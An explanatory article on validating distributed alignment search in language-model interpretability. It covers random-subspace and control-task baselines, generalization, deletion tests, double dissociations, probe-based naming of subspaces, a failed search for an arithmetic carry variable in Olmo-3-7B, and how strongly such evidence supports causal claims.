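Repeatability was more informative when Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few features reappeared, although automatic descriptions of them could still sound plausible. DAS is different because the researcher supplies the answers that the swaps should produce. The parasite feature that joined gender to verb number used two directions that exist in the model and don't change with the seed. A second search would probably find much the same plane, even though English has no rule linking gender to verb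 number.

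## Which tests show that a subspace carries the variable it is named for?

Repeated searches can find the same wrong subspace, so researchers need tests that a wrong subspace would fail. A swap can succeed for reasons other than the intended one. Any disturbance of the state might change the answer, or the search might have learned the task itself or fitted its training examples. The network might not need the subspace, or the subspace might force outputs in general or carry a different variable.

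### Would any disturbance change the answer?

The simplest control is to swap a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* uses this control on prompts such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green", followed by another mention of the cup. The proposed variable is the context, reality or painting, from which Qwen2.5-3B takes the colour. Swapping a single DAS direction made the model name the painting's colour in 88 percent of held-out cases. Swapping either a random direction or the difference-of-means direction did so in 58 percent, so the paper counts only the 30-point difference as evidence.

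The study attributes the high floor to colour information that leaks through any direction. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the swap formula, because a random direction in a space of about 2,000 dimensions contains on average only about 1/2,000 of the squared difference between two states. In a later experiment with other prompts, random eight-dimensional subspaces changed only 28 to 38 percent of answers, although they should leak more than a single direction. Part of the floor may therefore come from prompts where the model would have named the painting's colour without any swap.

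One random draw isn't enough of a control. When the researchers added random directions of equal length to the state, the share of answers that changed ranged from 2 to 57 percent across three draws. Differences from the control are also safer than ratios. Fadnavis and colleagues report that deleting their four-dimensional subspace in Gemma 2 2B did 1,050 times as much damage as deleting a random one, but that ratio is 42 percentage points divided by 0.04. In their larger models, random deletions had no effect, so the ratio was undefined.

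As with the persona subspace, changes to two subspaces of equal dimension can disturb a model by different amounts. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) matched the size of the change by moving states of the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct along a probe's direction for the carry, then equally far along three random directions at right angles to it. Moving along the carry direction changed the log-odds of the predicted answer by 0.004 more than moving along the random ones at one stage of the model's training, and by 0.002 less at another. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

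Tang and colleagues added noise of equal length inside and outside a 73-dimensional subspace. Accuracy fell quickly when the noise was inside and much less when it was outside, so the length of the noise can't explain the difference. But the noise doesn't correspond to a value of any variable, so the experiment can't show which variable the subspace carries.

All these controls, like the random rotations in the Alpaca study, are chosen without training, so a learned subspace may beat them only because gradient descent is good at finding directions that change outputs.

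### Did the search learn the task itself?

A *control task* tests whether the search for a subspace can also fit arbitrary labels. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks for probes in 2019. They assigned each word a random label and measured how well a probe could learn these labels. If the probe learns the random labels as well as the real ones, its accuracy on the real ones is little evidence about the network.

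As a control for DAS, the researcher repeats the search with different target answers for the swaps but the same inputs, site, dimension and training procedure. In a task about verb number, for example, the swaps might have to produce two unrelated words instead of "is" and "are". The original search's margin over this control is better evidence than its margin over a random subspace, because both searches had the same chance to exploit the network. CausalGym used such a control, and it removed most of DAS's lead over simpler methods.

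The control has to use the same method as the main result. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, probes trained on real colour labels reached 69 to 84 percent accuracy, while probes trained on shuffled labels reached 25 to 27 percent, where chance is 25. This shows that the probes had not memorised the labels, but distributed alignment search (DAS) has a different training objective and needs its own control.

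A control with arbitrary labels can also be too easy to pass. A search may fail on them because no direction in the state separates the classes, but it could still succeed on a false rule built from features the network does have, like the rule that tied verb number to gender. A false rule as regular as the proposed one is therefore a stricter control. When Sutter, Yao and colleagues tested a false rule in which the carry changes sums by 3 instead of 10, their search in Llama did as well as it had with 10.

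### Does the result hold for new inputs?

A search can also fit quirks of its training prompts. The discourse-context study trained a subspace on one sentence template for paintings and tested it on sentences with "shows", "depicts" and "according to". The swaps still worked in 98 to 100 percent of cases, so the subspace doesn't depend on the template. It could still have a fault that appears on every prompt, like the swap through GPT-2's dormant pathway.

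An average over new inputs can also hide where a causal model fails. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, group inputs by whether swaps between them succeed in both directions:

1. Keep only inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Choose a site or subspace for the variable.
3. Swap values between each pair of inputs, once in each direction, and link the two inputs if both results match the causal model.
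4. Look for a large group in which at least 98 percent of pairs have a link.
5. Train a classifier to predict which group an input belongs to, and repeat the swaps on new inputs.

The last step matters because selecting inputs for successful swaps will produce some good groups by chance.

In one experiment, a version of GPT-2 Small had learned to compute "(A and B) or C", with A, B and C each true half the time. One site had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 78 percent for the final answer. The method separated inputs by whether "A and B" was true. When "A and B" is false, the answer equals C, so a site that holds only C appears to hold the answer.

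A short calculation supports this reading. Swapping C gives the wrong result only if C is false in the source and the two inputs differ on "A and B". This happens with probability 1/2 × 3/8, or 19 percent, so a site holding only C would score 81 percent. The observed 78 percent is therefore roughly what a near-perfect match for C would produce, although it looks like an imperfect match for the answer. Li and colleagues then added "A and B" to the causal model and repeated the procedure, which also separated A from B.

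In their second experiment, they gave Gemma-2-2B-Instruct ten statements like "John fills a cup with beer" and asked who had filled the cup. They hypothesized that the model finds the answer through the statement's position in the list. Swapping whole states in layer 15 worked in both directions for only 24 percent of pairs, mostly in the first three positions and the last. On new inputs from those positions, IIA was 90 percent. When a classifier selected inputs using sparse-autoencoder features instead of positions, IIA was 98 percent. The hypothesis is therefore accurate for statements near the ends of the list but not for those in the middle.

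When two inputs share the same value of a variable, the causal model predicts that a swap between them changes nothing, so even a subspace with no effect can pass the test. For the language people speak in a city, a multi-task DAS subspace in Llama-3.1-8B had a held-out IIA of 14.3 percent, but about 98 percent among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace separates a few major languages, but the result is equally consistent with a subspace that hardly affects the language. Researchers should therefore also report how many pairs in each group require a different answer after the swap.

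### Does the network need the subspace?

Swaps test whether changing a subspace is enough to change the answer, but not whether the network needs the subspace. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) tests both on Llama-3.1-70B, by deleting the part of the state inside the subspace to test necessity and keeping only that part to test sufficiency.

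The drop in accuracy after deleting a subspace is weak evidence of which variable the subspace carries. In the two-neuron AND network, setting the coordinate for p to zero makes the network output "false" for every input, so its accuracy falls from 100 to 75 percent. Setting the coordinate for q to zero has exactly the same effect, as does deleting the direction (1, 1)/√2, which mixes p and q.

Deleting a subspace can also be misleading about whether the network needs it. Accuracy may survive because another part of the network takes over, or collapse because the deletion produces activations unlike those the network normally has. Deleting directions one at a time is even less reliable. In the date experiment, Fadnavis and colleagues found that deleting four directions together did 59 times as much damage as expected from their separate effects. But they had trained this subspace using deletion,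 so a more independent test would train a subspace on swaps and then delete it.

### Is the subspace a general lever on the output?

Intervening on a subspace near the output might force many answers even if the subspace doesn't carry the proposed variable. Researchers can test for this with a *double dissociation*, in which each of two subspaces changes its own answer but not the other's. The discourse-context study gave Qwen a rule that sorts blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. It trained one DAS subspace on the colour the model outputs and another on the person's name it outputs.

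| Subspace trained on | Reported colour changed | Person changed |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100% | 0% |
| Person | 32% | 100% |

An intervention that could force any answer would have changed both columns. The researchers conclude that the model keeps the colour it reports separate from the colour it reasons with. But we would also expect the zero if the first subspace controlled only colour words and the second mainly controlled names. Where the researchers swapped states makes this explanation more plausible, because layer 34 of 36 comes just after the attention heads that they credit with writing colours to the output.

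In Falcon3-3B, intervening on the colour subspace at layer 13 of 22 also changed the person in 49 percent of cases. Each figure comes from a single DAS run. The researchers also cite the low mean cosine between the two subspaces, 0.11 in Qwen and 0.17 in Falcon3, but low overlap doesn't guarantee separate effects. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026), steering one feature often affected several concepts, even where the features hardly interacted.

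Another experiment in the discourse-context study tests the lever explanation more directly. Suppose the cup is green in the base prompt's painting and red in the source prompt's painting. The swap should make the model answer "green" if the subspace carries the context, and "red" if it carries a colour word. In three Qwen models, the answer usually changed to the colour in the base prompt's painting, and the source's colour appeared in at most 13 percent of cases. This is good evidence that the subspace selects a context.

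*Transfer* tests whether a subspace works in other tasks that should use the same variable. The researchers trained an eight-dimensional subspace on one kind of context, such as a hypothetical, and used it unchanged on others, such as beliefs and the past:

**transfer index = (rate on other contexts − random rate) / (rate on its own context − random rate)**

The index, which is 1 when the subspace works as well on other contexts as on its own, averaged 0.73 in Qwen, 0.89 in Pythia-2.8b and 0.71 in Falcon3. The researchers had set a threshold of 0.7 in advance, and individual runs in Qwen and Falcon3 fell slightly below it. Transfer alone would not have ruled out that the subspace only controls which answer the model gives, because all the contexts used the same four colours as answers.

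Failed transfer is also hard to interpret. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) finds that the directions for a digit in three-digit sums change with the next higher digit. A digit's direction from one context did not work in another until the researchers applied a fitted rotation, and control maps did not help. The contexts therefore shared a low-dimensional code for digits but used different directions for it.

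### Does the subspace have the right name?

Two variables can make the same predictions for every swap in an experiment. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* gives an example from arithmetic verification, where a model judges whether an equation is correct. In three instruction-tuned models, DAS found a subspace that could turn wrong judgements into right ones, which suggested that the subspace represented truth.

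Suppose a model labels the equation 7 + 5 = 13 as true. If we swap in the subspace's value from a false equation that the model labels as false, it also labels 7 + 5 = 13 as false. This correction would happen whether the subspace carried the truth of the equation or only the model's prediction. To distinguish the two, researchers trained probes on the subspace. On held-out samples, a probe for the truth was at chance, while a probe for the model's prediction was perfect, so the subspace carried the prediction.

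These two results also imply that the model's verdicts on those samples were unrelated to the truth. If the model had usually been right, a perfect readout of its verdict would have predicted the truth better than chance. A test can distinguish a subspace that carries the model's verdict from one that carries the truth only on equations that the model often misjudges, so filtering the data to correct answers, as many DAS experiments do, would have hidden the mistake.

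Decoding with a linear probe can miss a variable that is encoded non-linearly, and it can only compare variables that researchers think to test. It is most useful after a successful swap, when researchers still need to determine which of several correlated variables the subspace holds.

### What does a failed search for the carry show?

Most of these tests guard against false positives, but a search can also miss a variable that is present. Dalton used Boundless DAS to look for the carry in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, comparing an early stage of its post-training with the final model. The model wrote out its working for four-digit sums, and the swaps had to change exactly one digit of the answer.

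For example, 2,314 + 1,523 = 3,837 has no carry into the tens column, but 2,419 + 1,338 = 3,757 does. Both answers end in 7, so the ones digit doesn't distinguish the two cases. Replacing the first sum's carry with the second's should change 3,837 to 3,847, with the other digits unchanged.

The search used 1,024 training pairs and tried four layers and two token positions, with three random starting points at the selected site. It selected layer 7 and 2,137 of the state's 4,096 dimensions in the early model and 2,102 in the final one. On 64 held-out pairs, the swap produced the predicted answer once in the early model (1.6 percent) and eight times in the final one (12.5 percent). Chance variation can't explain the low success rate, since a 95 percent interval for eight out of 64 reaches only about 23 percent. Scores on the 256 pairs used to select the site were similarly low, at 3.1 and 9.4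 percent.

This negative result is informative because DAS can raise scores even in some random networks, yet here it failed with a subspace half the size of the state. The failure counts against a linear carry variable that researchers can swap at the tested sites. The subspace's size isn't evidence that the carry is spread over half of the state, because a search that finds no working subspace doesn't show where the variable is.

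The result doesn't show that the model lacks a carry, or that its carry is non-linear. Dalton also replaced whole states, which would transfer a non-linear code too. After screening 31 layer boundaries on a small sample, Dalton selected an intervention on eight tokens at layer 27, but this intervention never produced the full predicted answer on 64 new pairs. The model may recompute the carry from digits in earlier tokens, which the swap leaves unchanged. Alternatively, it may add without a separate carry, or use a code that depends on the neighbouring digits.

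A smaller experiment gives some evidence that carry information passes through these states. On 15 pairs of naturally written solutions, patching the whole state raised the log-odds of the predicted digit by 0.2 to 0.4. Dalton treats this result as exploratory because the larger controlled test had failed. Running DAS on a variable that whole-state patching does transfer would help show whether the search method or the carry hypothesis was at fault.

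### Which claims does the evidence support?

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) divide claims about networks into three levels. An *associational* claim is that two things vary together, an *interventional* claim is that changing one changes the other on average, and a *counterfactual* claim is about what would have happened in one particular case. Evidence at one level can't by itself support a claim at a higher level. These levels apply to subspaces as follows.

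| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A probe decodes the variable | The information is available at this site | The network uses it |
| Swaps beat random subspaces and control tasks | The subspace controls the answer on the tested prompts | It is the network's only mechanism |
| Deletion does more harm than matched deletions | Performance depends on the subspace on average | A particular answer depended on it |
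| Swaps transfer where they should and have no effect elsewhere | The subspace acts as a reusable variable in these tasks | It does so in all contexts |

Joshi and colleagues distinguish necessity from uniqueness, because a network that needs one subspace may also need another. They also say that activation patching gives only interventional evidence, because a counterfactual claim requires a model of what stays fixed. One could object that a language model computes the same output probabilities for the same input, so researchers can rerun a prompt with a changed state and observe the result. Joshi and colleagues leave open when such a rerun counts as a true counterfactual.

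Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could suggest more than the evidence supported. They judged the strength of a claim mainly by its verb, treating "encodes", for example, as a strong claim. Some researchers probably use such verbs loosely, so Joshi and colleagues call these cases potential gaps rather than errors. For the painting experiment, it would be more precise to say that swapping one learned direction in layer 34 changed the answer 30 percentage points more often than swapping a random one.
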